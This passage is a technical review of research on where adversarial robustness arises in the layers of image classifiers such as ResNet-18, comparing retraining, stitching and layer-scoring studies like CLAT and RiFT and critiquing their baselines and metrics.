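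Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured how much the features in each layer of ResNet-18 changed between one step of an attack and the next, divided by the size of the current features. On CIFAR-10, these changes were also markedly smaller in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. The changes shrank quickly in every layer as the attack went on, though at different rates.

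This quantity compares two attacked images, while the perturbation-to-signal ratio compares an attacked image with a clean one. It can be close to zero at the end of an attack even if the features are very far from the clean ones. Hou and colleagues used it to save computation by recalculating a layer only when its input had changed enough.

### Low-rank features

In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) tried to limit the growth of perturbations without training on any attacked images. They added a term to the loss that pushes the features of all images towards a space with few dimensions. In one ResNet-18 they applied the term just before the final linear layer. In another they also applied it before stage 4, where the network has 16,384 features per image.

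On CIFAR-10, the same relative change in the pixels produced a smaller relative change in the features of the low-rank networks than in those of an ordinary network. The comparison used the square of the perturbation-to-signal ratio, measured at the input and before the final linear layer.

Sanyal and colleagues also measured the layer cushion, which for a clean image is

‖Wz‖ / (‖W‖_F ‖z‖),

where z is the layer's input, W is its weight matrix and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For a whole dataset, the cushion is the smallest value over all the images. A high cushion means that the layer magnifies the clean signal strongly relative to the size of its weights.

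For example, a layer that multiplies one feature by 3 and another by 1 has ‖W‖_F = 3.16. A signal in the first feature grows threefold and has a cushion of 0.95, while a signal in the second stays the same size and has a cushion of 0.32. Random noise typically grows by a factor of 2.24, so it shrinks relative to the first signal but more than doubles relative to the second. An adversarial change can grow more than random noise because the attacker can direct it at the first feature, where it grows threefold whatever the signal is.

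The cushions were highest in the low-rank networks, lower in the ordinary ResNet-18 and lowest in an untrained network. Applying the extra term only before the final layer raised the cushions in stages 1, 2 and 4. The cushion in stage 3 rose only in the network that also had the term directly after that stage.

Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 26.7% accuracy and the two low-rank versions kept 31.3% and 37.6%. Stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to zero at this perturbation size, so this attack was too weak to establish how robust any of the three networks was.

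Sanyal and colleagues recognised that low-rank features might cause gradient masking, so they also tested their networks on adversarial images made for an ordinary network. The low-rank version of the larger ResNet-50 failed this test, keeping 78.5% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 56.8% on the transferred images. A low perturbation-to-signal ratio can mislead in the same way as a high robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed the perturbations that would have grown.

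### When an attacked image leaves its neighbours

In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço looked for the layer at which an attacked image is no longer more similar to its own clean version than to other images. They studied a WideResNet-28-10 and DENSER, a network with ten convolutional layers designed by an evolutionary search, both with standard training on CIFAR-10. They attacked correctly classified images with 100 steps of APGD-CE, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

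A separate t-SNE map for each layer shows every image's features as a point on a flat surface. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together. An attacked image counts as overlapping with its clean version if their two points are closer together than the clean point is to any clean image of another class. The share of overlapping pairs is 1 if the layer keeps all pairs together and 0 if it separates them all.

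The share was close to 1 in the first layers of both networks. In the WideResNet, it fell most steeply in the last of the three groups of blocks. It was almost zero after that group's first block at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and after its second block at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The separation occurs mostly in what this report calls the late layers. Valentim and colleagues describe it as arising early, by which they mean before the final convolution.

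This result is compatible with the early gap that Bakiskan and colleagues found, because the share of overlapping pairs stays at 1 until the change caused by a perturbation exceeds the distance to images of other classes. A perturbation could double in size at each of several early layers before the share suddenly falls.

The maps can also distort the features. To fit thousands of dimensions onto a flat surface, t-SNE prioritises keeping neighbours together over preserving distances, so the width of a cluster or the gap between two clusters may mean little. The result also depends on settings such as the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours considered for each point, which Valentim and colleagues set to 50. Each layer has its own map with its own scale, so distances on different maps are not directly comparable. Comparing distances only within a map reduces this last problem but not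 the others.

In DENSER, at the ℓ∞ budget, the share dropped sharply at one of the early convolutions, returned almost to 1 a few layers later and finally fell to zero. The later layers may have discarded the change, or the map of the early layer may have exaggerated it. Measuring the distances in the original features would help to decide between these explanations. Cianfarani and colleagues, whose earlier work Valentim and colleagues cite, compared features without such maps. They found that in undefended networks, the features of clean and attacked images were usually similar in the early layers and had almost nothing in common at the last one.

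Valentim and colleagues examined only one trained copy of each network. When they retrained the models, they could not reproduce the WideResNet's results, and they suggest that how a network is trained may affect where its features separate.

### Growth concentrated in one step

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues tested whether most of the growth happens in one or two places. After each part of the network, they measured the average squared change per feature and divided it by the value for the part before. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gives eight ratios, from the pixels to the class scores. The measure is closely related to the criticality index, which other researchers use to choose layers for fine-tuning. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, all at 8/255. The last column of the table gives the largest ratio as a share of the sum of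 all the ratios, averaged over the attacked images.

| Images | Network | Most common place of the largest growth | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Last features to class scores | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | Last features to class scores | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Stage 3 to stage 4 | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | Fourth to fifth group of layers | 77.6% |
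| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Stage 3 to stage 4 | 75.7% |
| ImageNet | VGG-13 | Pixels to first group of layers | 78.4% |

Yun and colleagues also measured the growth caused by random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and used it to set a threshold for each step. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 97.5% of the attacked images exceeded at least one threshold, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. However, crops and flips are easy to distinguish from attacks because they change the pixels a lot and the class scores very little, while an attack does the opposite. Noise is a fairer comparison because it can change the input image as little as an attack does.

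Where the growth is largest depends partly on how it is measured. Yun and colleagues adjusted for the number of features but did not divide by the size of the clean signal. To give one class a probability of 99.99% and split the rest equally among the other nine, a network needs a score for that class about 11 higher than each of the others. The features just before the scores are averages over many positions and may be much smaller. An attack that reverses a confident prediction can therefore produce a very large growth figure at the last step, even if the change is no larger relative to the clean scores than it was relative to the clean features.

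The shares also exaggerate how concentrated the growth is, because growth factors multiply rather than add. Suppose seven steps each double the squared change and an eighth multiplies it by 100. The eighth accounts for 88% of the sum of the factors, but the other seven together multiply the squared change by 128, which is more than the eighth does.

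## Retraining part of the network to find which part matters

Measuring how a perturbation grows describes a network's response to an attack. A more direct test is to change one part of the network and see whether its robustness changes too. Several groups have done this by combining standard and adversarial training in a single network:

1. Train the whole network in one way, for example on unaltered images only.
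2. Choose a cut-off point and freeze the weights on one side of it.
3. Reinitialise the weights on the other side, which means replacing them with random numbers.
4. Train only these weights in the other way, for example on adversarial examples.
5. Attack the finished network as a whole and measure its robust accuracy.

Repeating this with different cut-off points shows how robustness depends on which layers had adversarial training.

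In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues used an early version of the method. They started from an adversarially trained WideResNet that kept 45.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, then retrained its last few blocks on unaltered images. Retraining only the final layers made the network slightly more robust, but robustness dropped suddenly when they retrained more blocks. They concluded that a network's robustness comes mainly from its deep features, which the final layers receive as input. Two later studies extended the method and concluded that the early layers matter most. These conclusions are compatible, since every earlier layer helps to produce the deep features.

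### Six modules in four networks

Siddiqui and Breuel applied the method to ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-11 and VGG-16. They divided each network into six modules, which in ResNet-18 are the stem, the four stages and the final linear layer. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 200 steps. Whenever they retrained modules adversarially, they left half the images in each batch unaltered to preserve clean accuracy.

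Siddiqui and Breuel found that robustness depended on the early modules in all four networks. Retraining a standard network's early modules adversarially made it robust, but retraining only its late modules did not. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on unaltered images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

Siddiqui and Breuel then moved the cut-off through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The gains levelled off after the first seven layers, not counting the convolutions on the shortcuts. These layers are the stem, stage 1 and the first block of stage 2, and together they hold about 3% of the weights. In the main text, Siddiqui and Breuel attribute the largest gain to the first layer, but in a figure caption they write that no single layer contributes significantly and that the effects accumulate. Both statements can be true if the first layer's gain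 was the largest of several modest ones.

A robust network might also need a particular pairing of early and late modules, which a single cut-off would miss. Siddiqui and Breuel therefore retrained ResNet-18 with every possible combination of modules and compared the median accuracy with and without each module. The median robust accuracy fell whenever the initial modules lacked adversarial training. An individual combination could still be an exception to this pattern, but Siddiqui and Breuel reported none.

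Later modules mattered more for larger images. This was already visible on Imagenette, ten ImageNet classes with images 224 pixels wide. In a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, stages 2 to 4 were also dominant. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the network must use a larger area of the image to recognise a larger object, and that the first modules contain too few of the weights. The ImageNet experiment also used one-step adversarial training, a budget of 4/255 and no unaltered images during retraining, so image size may not explain the whole shift.

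### Resetting layers and comparing their features

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) introduced a simpler test, which resets one layer of a trained network to its initial random weights without retraining. Siddiqui and Breuel applied this test to ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, resetting an early layer of a standard network tended to raise its accuracy under attack. They took this as further evidence that the vulnerability arises in the early layers and that training creates it.

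Higher accuracy under attack after resetting a layer is weak evidence that the layer was responsible for the weakness. A standard network's accuracy under attack starts at almost 0%, and resetting a layer often ruins its accuracy on clean images. A network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 whatever the attacker does, so only a score well above 10% would suggest that the reset had removed a real weakness.

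Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the features of clean and attacked images. After each stage of ResNet-50, they sampled the channel values at single positions and plotted them with t-SNE and two similar methods. In a standard network, the two sets of features already differed after stage 1 and hardly overlapped after stage 4. An attacked image of a cat therefore seems to produce features that no ordinary image produces, rather than the usual features of a dog. In an adversarially trained network, the two sets nearly coincided. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks that still succeed against such a network imitate the ordinary features of another class, which would make them harder to detect.

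All three mapping methods gave the same picture, so distortion by t-SNE alone probably does not explain it. Cianfarani and colleagues, however, had found that clean and attacked images have similar features in the early layers. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) cites evidence that the similarity measure behind that finding can give high values for the early layers of networks that behave very differently. The early features may therefore differ more than that measure indicates, but a difference in stage 1 does not necessarily cause the wrong answer.

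### Eight combinations with controls

Reinitialising part of a network can change its accuracy even if the type of training stays the same. To account for this, Bakiskan and colleagues tried every combination of training type and order for the two sides of the cut-off, eight in all. The four in which both sides had the same type of training served as controls.

They used ten-step PGD in training and 100 steps in testing, both at 8/255. The table gives their results for the ResNet with the cut-off after stage 1. "Front" means the stem and stage 1, and "back" means everything after them.

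| Trained first, then frozen | Reinitialised and trained second | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, standard | Back, standard | 93.94% | 0.00% |
| Front, standard | Back, adversarial | 83.02% | 43.10% |
| Front, adversarial | Back, standard | 92.03% | 1.43% |
| Front, adversarial | Back, adversarial | 84.12% | 47.53% |
| Back, standard | Front, standard | 94.36% | 0.00% |
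| Back, standard | Front, adversarial | 16.98% | 13.58% |
| Back, adversarial | Front, standard | 89.39% | 0.21% |
| Back, adversarial | Front, adversarial | 84.04% | 47.92% |

Two of these networks have a standard front and an adversarially trained back, but one keeps 43.10% accuracy under attack and the other 0.21%, because their parts were trained in a different order. When the back is trained second, it can learn to rely on the front's features that an attacker can't easily change. When the front is trained second, it learns whatever helps on unaltered images, and the back can no longer adapt. This raises clean accuracy from 84% to 89% but removes almost all of the robustness.

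Adversarially training the early layers while keeping the later layers frozen at their standard-trained weights almost failed, with 16.98% clean accuracy. The same procedure worked much better when more layers were trained, reaching 78.61% clean and 45.81% robust accuracy when the trained part extended through stage 3.

The next table shows results for two of the combinations at different points in the network. In both, the front layers were trained first, then frozen while the back layers were trained. The loss is the average on attacked images. For comparison, the network with only standard training had 0.00% robust accuracy and a loss of 38.1, and the network with only adversarial training had 48.38% robust accuracy and a loss of 1.6.

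| Cut-off after | Adversarial front, standard back: robust accuracy | Loss | Standard front, adversarial back: robust accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 0.00% | 36.1 | 47.11% | 1.7 |
| Stage 1 | 1.43% | 19.8 | 43.10% | 1.8 |
| Stage 2 | 12.47% | 10.7 | 17.45% | 2.4 |
| Stage 3 | 29.34% | 6.8 | Training failed | – |
| Stage 4 | 45.05% | 2.3 | Training failed | – |

Adversarially trained weights in roughly the first quarter of the layers halved the loss but added almost nothing to robust accuracy. Bakiskan and colleagues based their conclusion about early layers on the loss, which fell almost exponentially as more layers, starting from the input, were adversarially trained.

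### Why accuracy and loss disagree

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, while the loss depends on the probability the network gives the correct class. Bakiskan and colleagues give a two-class example in which a network that assigns the wrong class a probability of 0.51 makes the same error as one that assigns it 0.99, but the losses are 0.71 and 4.61. They argue that when accuracy is close to zero, the loss can show progress that accuracy does not.

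The losses in the table are far larger than in this example. A loss of 38.1 corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the correct class, and a loss of 19.8 to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The second network is less confident in its mistakes, but an attacker fools both networks almost every time.

The size of such losses also depends on the scale of the class scores. Halving all ten scores would roughly halve a loss of 38 without changing any predictions. In the controls with standard training on both sides, the loss ranged from 35.9 to 58.0 depending on the cut-off, although robust accuracy was always 0.00%. Part of the fall from 38.1 to 19.8 may therefore reflect smaller scores rather than greater resistance to the attack.

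Most of the gain in robust accuracy came where the loss was falling comparatively slowly. Extending the adversarially trained front part of the network from stage 1 to stage 4 raised robust accuracy by almost 44 points. It lowered the loss by another 17.5, about as much as the stem and stage 1 had.

For the opposite combination, even the loss suggests that the back matters more. With a standard stem and stage 1 and an adversarially trained back, the loss was 1.8, close to that of the fully adversarial network. Bakiskan and colleagues left this combination out of their plots because training failed at the later cut-offs, where the network guessed at random. They took those failures as evidence that early layers matter and suggested that the perturbation had grown too large for the back to learn anything. In the successful runs at earlier cut-offs, which are equally informative, standard training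 of the stem and stage 1 did little harm.

With the cut-off after stage 2, the two combinations performed about equally, at 12.47% and 17.45%. The back holds 94% of the weights at this cut-off, so the front has a large effect for its size. In VGG, the front became important at an earlier cut-off. With its first three convolutions standard and frozen, the network reached 22.65% robust accuracy, compared with 42.60% for the control. With the first four standard and frozen, it failed to learn.

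### One layer at a time

The best support for the paper's title, *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, comes from experiments with single layers. Bakiskan and colleagues took the fully adversarial ResNet, reinitialised one layer and retrained only that layer on unaltered images. Robust accuracy, initially 48.38%, fell most when the layer was near the input:

| Retrained layer | Robust accuracy afterwards |
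|---|---|
| Convolution in the stem | 14% |
| One convolution in stage 1 | 13% to 25% |
| One convolution in stage 2 | 16% to 31% |
| One convolution in stage 3 | 24% to 34% |
| One convolution in stage 4 | 33% to 39% |
| Final linear layer | 45% |

The table leaves out the convolutions on the shortcuts. The number of weights can't explain this order, because the higher-ranked layers have fewer weights. The stem convolution has 1,728, while the last convolution in stage 4 has about 2.4 million. CLAT, the fine-tuning method in the next section, instead ranks layers by how much a perturbation grows across each one.

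In the reverse experiment, no single adversarially trained layer could make an otherwise standard network robust, and robust accuracy always stayed below 10%. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers may be chance, but the fall from 48% to 14% is much too large to be chance.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that retraining the stem and stage 1 of a robust network with standard training, while the other layers stay frozen, destroys its robustness. They disagree on whether adversarial training of the later layers can make up for standard training of the early ones. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that it can't, but Bakiskan and colleagues measured 43.10% accuracy under attack when only the stem and stage 1 had standard training.

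The difference between the two versions of the network probably explains much of this disagreement. Siddiqui and Breuel used the ImageNet version, while Bakiskan and colleagues seem to have used the small-image version, since their diagram shows no pooling after the stem. Each final output of stage 1 depends on an input area 43 pixels wide in the ImageNet version, which is wider than the whole image, but only 11 pixels wide in the small-image version. The small-image version reaches a similar width, 45 pixels, only at the third convolution of stage 3.

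Siddiqui and Breuel's "early layers" can therefore combine information from the entire image, which makes it doubtful that their CIFAR-10 results are about low-level features such as edges. By this measure, their first two modules correspond to most of the first four in Bakiskan and colleagues' network. The same calculation supports Siddiqui and Breuel's explanation for ImageNet, where 43 pixels cover less than a fifth of the image's width.

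Three differences in training may also have contributed:

- Siddiqui and Breuel mixed unaltered images into adversarial retraining. This rewards the retrained layers for using features that are accurate on clean images but easy to attack. Bakiskan and colleagues mention no such mixing.
- The stored averages in batch normalisation depend on whether the network has been seeing clean or attacked images. Bakiskan and colleagues let the averages in frozen layers keep changing, because freezing them would have made retraining much harder. Siddiqui and Breuel specify only that they froze the weights. If they also froze the averages, their later layers received badly scaled features.
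- Siddiqui and Breuel trained for 300 epochs and mention no early stopping. Bakiskan and colleagues stopped after 80, soon after lowering the learning rate, to avoid robust overfitting.

Neither study used AutoAttack. A stronger attack would probably lower the 43.10%, but it would lower the 47.53% of the control as well.

In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) provide further evidence that the first stage can keep its weights from standard training. They took a ResNet-18 with standard training, reinitialised one or more of its four stages and trained only those adversarially on CIFAR-10. Retraining stage 1 alone reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Retraining stages 2 and 3 together gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network. They saw a similar pattern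 when they fine-tuned the chosen stages without reinitialising them.

Robust overfitting may explain part of that advantage. Gowda and colleagues' fully adversarially trained network overfitted strongly, while the one with retrained middle stages stayed fairly stable. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) found that resetting early layers during adversarial training often lowered robust accuracy on test images, while resetting stages 3 and 4 reduced overfitting. A layer can therefore affect the final accuracy through how much it memorises as well as how it handles a perturbation.

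### Joining two finished networks

Retraining lets one part of a network adapt to the other. Balogh and Jelasity limited this adaptation by joining the front of one trained ResNet-18 to the back of another, freezing both, and training only a small layer between them. This layer computes weighted sums of the channels at each position, plus a constant. They tested the joined networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and repeated each experiment three times.

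The last few layers of a standard network could replace those of a robust one with little loss of robustness. When standard layers replaced only the first few, the network kept some robustness, but when they replaced everything up to the middle or beyond, it kept practically none, even if the layer joining the two parts was trained adversarially. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that standard and robust networks differ most in the middle, where the features are already complex but do not yet separate the classes.

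In their controls, they cut a robust network in two and rejoined its halves with the extra layer, which they trained on unaltered images. Clean accuracy rose at almost every cut-off, but robustness disappeared when the cut was in the first half of the network. A small change was enough to destroy it. After stage 1, the extra layer has only 4,160 weights, and all the original layers kept their robust weights.

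In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg questioned how similar such interchangeable layers are. Starting from random noise, they generated images that the front network represents almost exactly like real ones, and trained the joining layer on them. The back network may not treat a generated image and its real counterpart as alike, so the joined network does well only if both networks ignore much the same differences between images. By this stricter test, standard and robust versions of ResNet-18 were less similar than Balogh and Jelasity had found, and robust networks resembled each other more than standard ones did. The test measures whether the joined network agrees with the back network's original predictions, not whether it resists attacks. It therefore does not explain why the last layers are replaceable, but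 it does not contradict the finding that robustness survives the replacement.

### Results from other networks and defences

Recent studies have tested the role of early layers in other settings, without repeating these experiments exactly. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, most of their robustness came from the shallow layers. The first block of standard CLIP resembled the third to sixth blocks of the robust versions, which suggests that fine-tuning moved ordinary feature extraction to later blocks and changed what the first block does.

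*DeepDefense* (2025) tested a loss term that aligns a layer's features with their gradients. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the term helped most in the first layer. Adding it to deeper layers brought smaller but noticeable gains. This supports the idea that defences work well near the input, but also that defending the first layer alone is not enough.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) found that shallow layers become robust early in standard training and later lose this robustness. This would fit Siddiqui and Breuel's suggestion that training creates the vulnerability, but the study mainly concerns natural corruptions such as noise and blur, which are much less harmful than an attack.

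### From retraining to exploitation

Siddiqui and Breuel describe adversarial retraining of the early layers as both necessary and sufficient for robustness. If it were sufficient, a network with adversarially trained early layers would be robust however the rest was trained. Bakiskan and colleagues' result of 1.43% rules this out for the stem and stage 1 of their network. Even if the early layers produce features that could support a robust classifier, this helps little when the later layers learn to rely on the fragile ones.

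Adversarial training of the early layers is necessary if no network can be robust without it. For the stem and stage 1, the robust accuracy of 43.10% without such training is strong evidence that it isn't necessary, and Gowda and colleagues' result also supports this. The case that it is necessary is stronger for stages 1 and 2 together, since leaving both standard reduced robust accuracy from 47.25% in the control to 17.45%.

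Later layers can't recover information that early layers have discarded, so early layers must matter in one sense. But a failed attempt to retrain the later layers doesn't prove that the early layers discarded the information needed. After stage 3, the small-image version still outputs far more numbers than the image contains, so the robust features may still be there, but the remaining layers may be unable to extract them, or training may fail to find a way to do so. A search for collisions like Bhagoji and colleagues' could distinguish these cases.

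A loss of robustness after retraining a layer also does not show that an attack exploits that layer in the original network. Balogh and Jelasity destroyed a network's robustness by adding a layer that the original did not have. Changing an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so it can greatly reduce robustness even if the original weakness was elsewhere. The fall to 14% after retraining the stem is evidence of this influence. With different later layers, the standard network's stem and stage 1 could have kept 43.10% of the images correct under attack. Much of the vulnerability therefore depends on what the later layers learn to do with the early features.

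## Fine-tuning only the layers judged most fragile

The retraining experiments chose layers by their position. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead scored every layer of a trained network for fragility, then trained only the highest-scoring one. It applied this method, Criticality-Leveraged Adversarial Training (CLAT), to ResNet-18 and six other networks. In ResNet-18, the highest-scoring layer was in stage 3, and training it raised robust accuracy by about two points.

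The method is meant to limit robust overfitting. Gopal and colleagues reason that some layers are already robust after a period of ordinary adversarial training and would only memorise the training images if trained further. They therefore freeze those layers and continue training only the fragile ones.

### Scoring the layers

The score is based on feature weakness, which measures how far an attacker can move a layer's output. For layer i it is

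W(i) = (1/Nᵢ) · E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂ ],

where Fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i for image x, Nᵢ is the number of values in that output, and E is the average over images. A layer's weakness depends on all the layers before it as well. To single out its own contribution, the criticality index divides by the weakness of the layer before:

C(i) = W(i) / W(i − 1).

If the weakness is 0.002 before a layer and 0.005 after it, the layer's index is 2.5. The first layer has no layer before it, so its index is W(1).

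Calculating this exactly would take a separate attack on every layer. Gopal and colleagues use one attack for all of them:

1. Take a small batch of training images and run PGD against the network's final output.
2. Pass the clean images through the network and store every layer's features.
3. Pass the attacked images through and store the features again.
4. Compute the weakness of each layer from the differences, then the ratios, and select the layers with the highest ratios.

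The ranking hardly depends on which images are in the batch. In more than 1,000 trials per network with random batches, the top five layers changed less than 5% of the time. Ten images were enough for DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. Scoring adds about 0.4% to the training time.

### Training the chosen layer

Gopal and colleagues select about 5% of a network's layers, which for ResNet-18 means one. They freeze all the others and minimise

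L(F(x), y) + λ · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂,

averaged over the training images. The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second is the change in the chosen layer's output under an attack aimed at that output, and λ sets its weight. The divisor W(i − 1) can be left out because the earlier layers are frozen, so training cannot change it.

Like TRADES, CLAT adds a stability term to the clean loss. The term in TRADES keeps the class probabilities stable, whereas CLAT's keeps the features of one layer stable and uses neither the label nor the final prediction.

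Training lowers the index of the chosen layer, and another layer may then rank higher, so Gopal and colleagues score all the layers again every ten epochs. CLAT's gain seems to depend on this reselection. Under AutoAttack, DenseNet-121 kept 47.56% accuracy after ordinary adversarial training and 49.91% with CLAT, but only 47.12% when the layers chosen at the start were kept throughout. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

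### Which layer of ResNet-18 ranks highest

At the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the five most critical layers of ResNet-18 were 11, 10, 4, 2 and 12, in that order. Gopal and colleagues do not say which stages these layers belong to, but they report that CLAT trains 590,000 weights, or 5.2% of the network. A 3 by 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights, and ResNet-18 has three of these, all in stage 3.

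Layer 11 is the second convolution of stage 3 if the count starts with the stem as layer 1 and skips the shortcuts, or the third if the count starts from 0. Both convolutions have exactly this size. Under either count, layer 11, which ranked first, is a middle layer, as are layers 10 and 12, while layers 4 and 2 are in stage 1. On CIFAR-100 the order was 12, 9, 5, 2 and 13, so a stage 3 layer again ranked first, followed by a mixture of early and middle layers.

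The layer ranked most fragile also changes during fine-tuning. It was layer 11 at epochs 70 and 80 but layer 4 at epoch 90. Layer 4 is a convolution in stage 1 with only 36,864 weights, so CLAT trained about 0.3% of the network for the last ten epochs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The published results for ResNet-18 include two controls, in which Gopal and colleagues used the same training objective on other layers:

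| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the whole network | 81.46% | 53.63% | 40.48% |
| Then CLAT on the most critical layer | 83.89% | 55.37% | 42.86% |
| Then CLAT on the least critical layers | 82.56% | 54.01% | 40.91% |
| Then CLAT on random layers | 78.02% | 51.03% | 33.50% |

CLAT improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. Gopal and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest robust accuracy, which is a cautious choice.

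Fine-tuning the most critical layers gave over nine points more accuracy under AutoAttack than fine-tuning random layers, but this result is hard to reconcile with the other control. A random choice should on average do better than the worst choice, yet random layers did 7.4 points worse than those with the lowest index. Either layers in the middle of the ranking are much more harmful to train than those at either end, or the random runs differed in some other way. In both cases, the difference between the most and least critical layers, about two points, is the better estimate of what the index contributes.

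Other published figures for ResNet-18 raise doubts about the baseline. Even after CLAT, Gopal and colleagues' network reaches only 40.48% under AutoAttack, well below the 44.28% that Gonçalves and colleagues measured and the 46.95% that Lin gives for PreAct ResNet-18, both with only ordinary adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for ResNet-18 with a fast training method that needs a fraction of the computation of training with multi-step attacks.

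The gap between accuracy under the two attacks is also strange. Replacing PGD-20 with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Gonçalves and colleagues' network by 4.8 points, while it lowered that of Gopal and colleagues' network by 13.2 points before CLAT and 12.5 after it. Gopal and colleagues' budget of 0.03, or 7.65/255, is slightly smaller than the usual one, which should have made both accuracies a little higher.

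The PGD baseline may come from another paper. Its two figures, 81.46% and 53.63%, match those in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) to the second decimal. The TRADES baselines also match, as do those for three other training methods in the 2024 preprint of *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely.

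If Gopal and colleagues did reuse these figures, the comparison under PGD is not quite fair, because Zhu and colleagues attacked with the full 8/255. In Lin's results, robust accuracy falls by about 3.4 points for each additional 1/255 between 8/255 and 12/255. At that rate, the smaller budget alone would account for about 1.2 points of CLAT's 1.7-point gain under PGD. The gain under AutoAttack is not affected, because Zhu and colleagues published no AutoAttack results to reuse.

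The tables also appear to contain copying errors. For example, in the comparison with random layers, the CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18 with CLAT are identical to those given elsewhere for VGG-19.

CLAT did help when Gopal and colleagues started from stronger networks. Applied after two other methods of robust fine-tuning, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.89% to 51.39% (TWINS) and from 48.95% to 53.21% (AutoLoRa). These gains are larger than the one over the weak baseline, so CLAT probably does improve robustness, though it is less certain that the improvement comes from finding the right layer.

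### What the index leaves out

Gopal and colleagues rank the layers after at least 50 epochs of adversarial training. Layer 11 is therefore the most critical layer of a network that is already fairly robust, and an ordinary ResNet-18 may have a different most critical layer. When they ran CLAT from the start of training, the network learned much more slowly, and they concluded that criticality emerges during adversarial training. They also applied CLAT to a ResNet-18 with standard training and reached 34.45% robust accuracy, but they do not name the layers it selected.

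In *A Few Large Shifts*, the largest growth in an ordinary ResNet-18 came at the final linear layer, which is not in CLAT's top five. The type of training may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two studies also divide the network and average the changes differently.

Using a single attack is another limitation. A layer's weakness is defined by the perturbation that changes its features most, but PGD searches for the one that most increases the loss at the output. The measured weakness is therefore too low at most layers, by amounts that can vary. For example, if the true weakness is 2 before a layer and 3 after it, the layer's index should be 1.5. If the attack produces only half the possible change before the layer but all of it after, the measured index is 3. AutoAttack gave the same top five layers for ResNet-18 as PGD, but it also attacks the output, so it could easily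 introduce the same error.

The formula gives a higher index to layers that reduce the number of outputs. Gopal and colleagues divide the ℓ2 norm by the number of outputs, but when every output changes by the same amount, the norm grows only with the square root of that number. A layer that halves the number of outputs therefore gets an index about 1.4 times as high as one that keeps it constant, even if the change per value is the same. In ResNet-18 this raises the index of the first convolution in stages 2, 3 and 4, which by the usual count includes layer 10 but not layer 11.

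The stem has the opposite problem, because the formula can practically never select it, even though retraining it did the most damage in Bakiskan and colleagues' experiments. If all 65,536 of the stem's outputs in the small-image version change by 0.03, its index is about 0.0001, while any later layer that merely preserves the weakness gets an index of 1. Yet layer 1 is among the top five in four of the other networks, perhaps because the numbering starts at 0 or the software doesn't follow the formula exactly.

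Finally, like all raw growth figures, the index depends on how the weights are scaled.

### RiFT: training the layer that matters least

Robust Critical Fine-Tuning (RiFT), a method by Zhu and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the layer whose weights matter least for robustness. It starts from an adversarially trained network and trains that layer on unaltered images to recover some clean accuracy, using capacity not needed for robustness.

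Its score, module robust criticality, measures the effect of changing a layer's weights instead of the image:

MRC(i) = max_{‖Δθᵢ‖₂ ≤ 0.1‖θᵢ‖₂} R(θ + Δθᵢ) − R(θ).

Here θᵢ is the weights of layer i, Δθᵢ is a change to those weights alone, and R is the average loss on attacked images. The score is the largest increase in this loss that a change of up to 10% in the layer's weights can cause. Because the limit is a percentage, the permitted change scales with the weights, so rescaling the layers, for example by multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten, does not affect the score.

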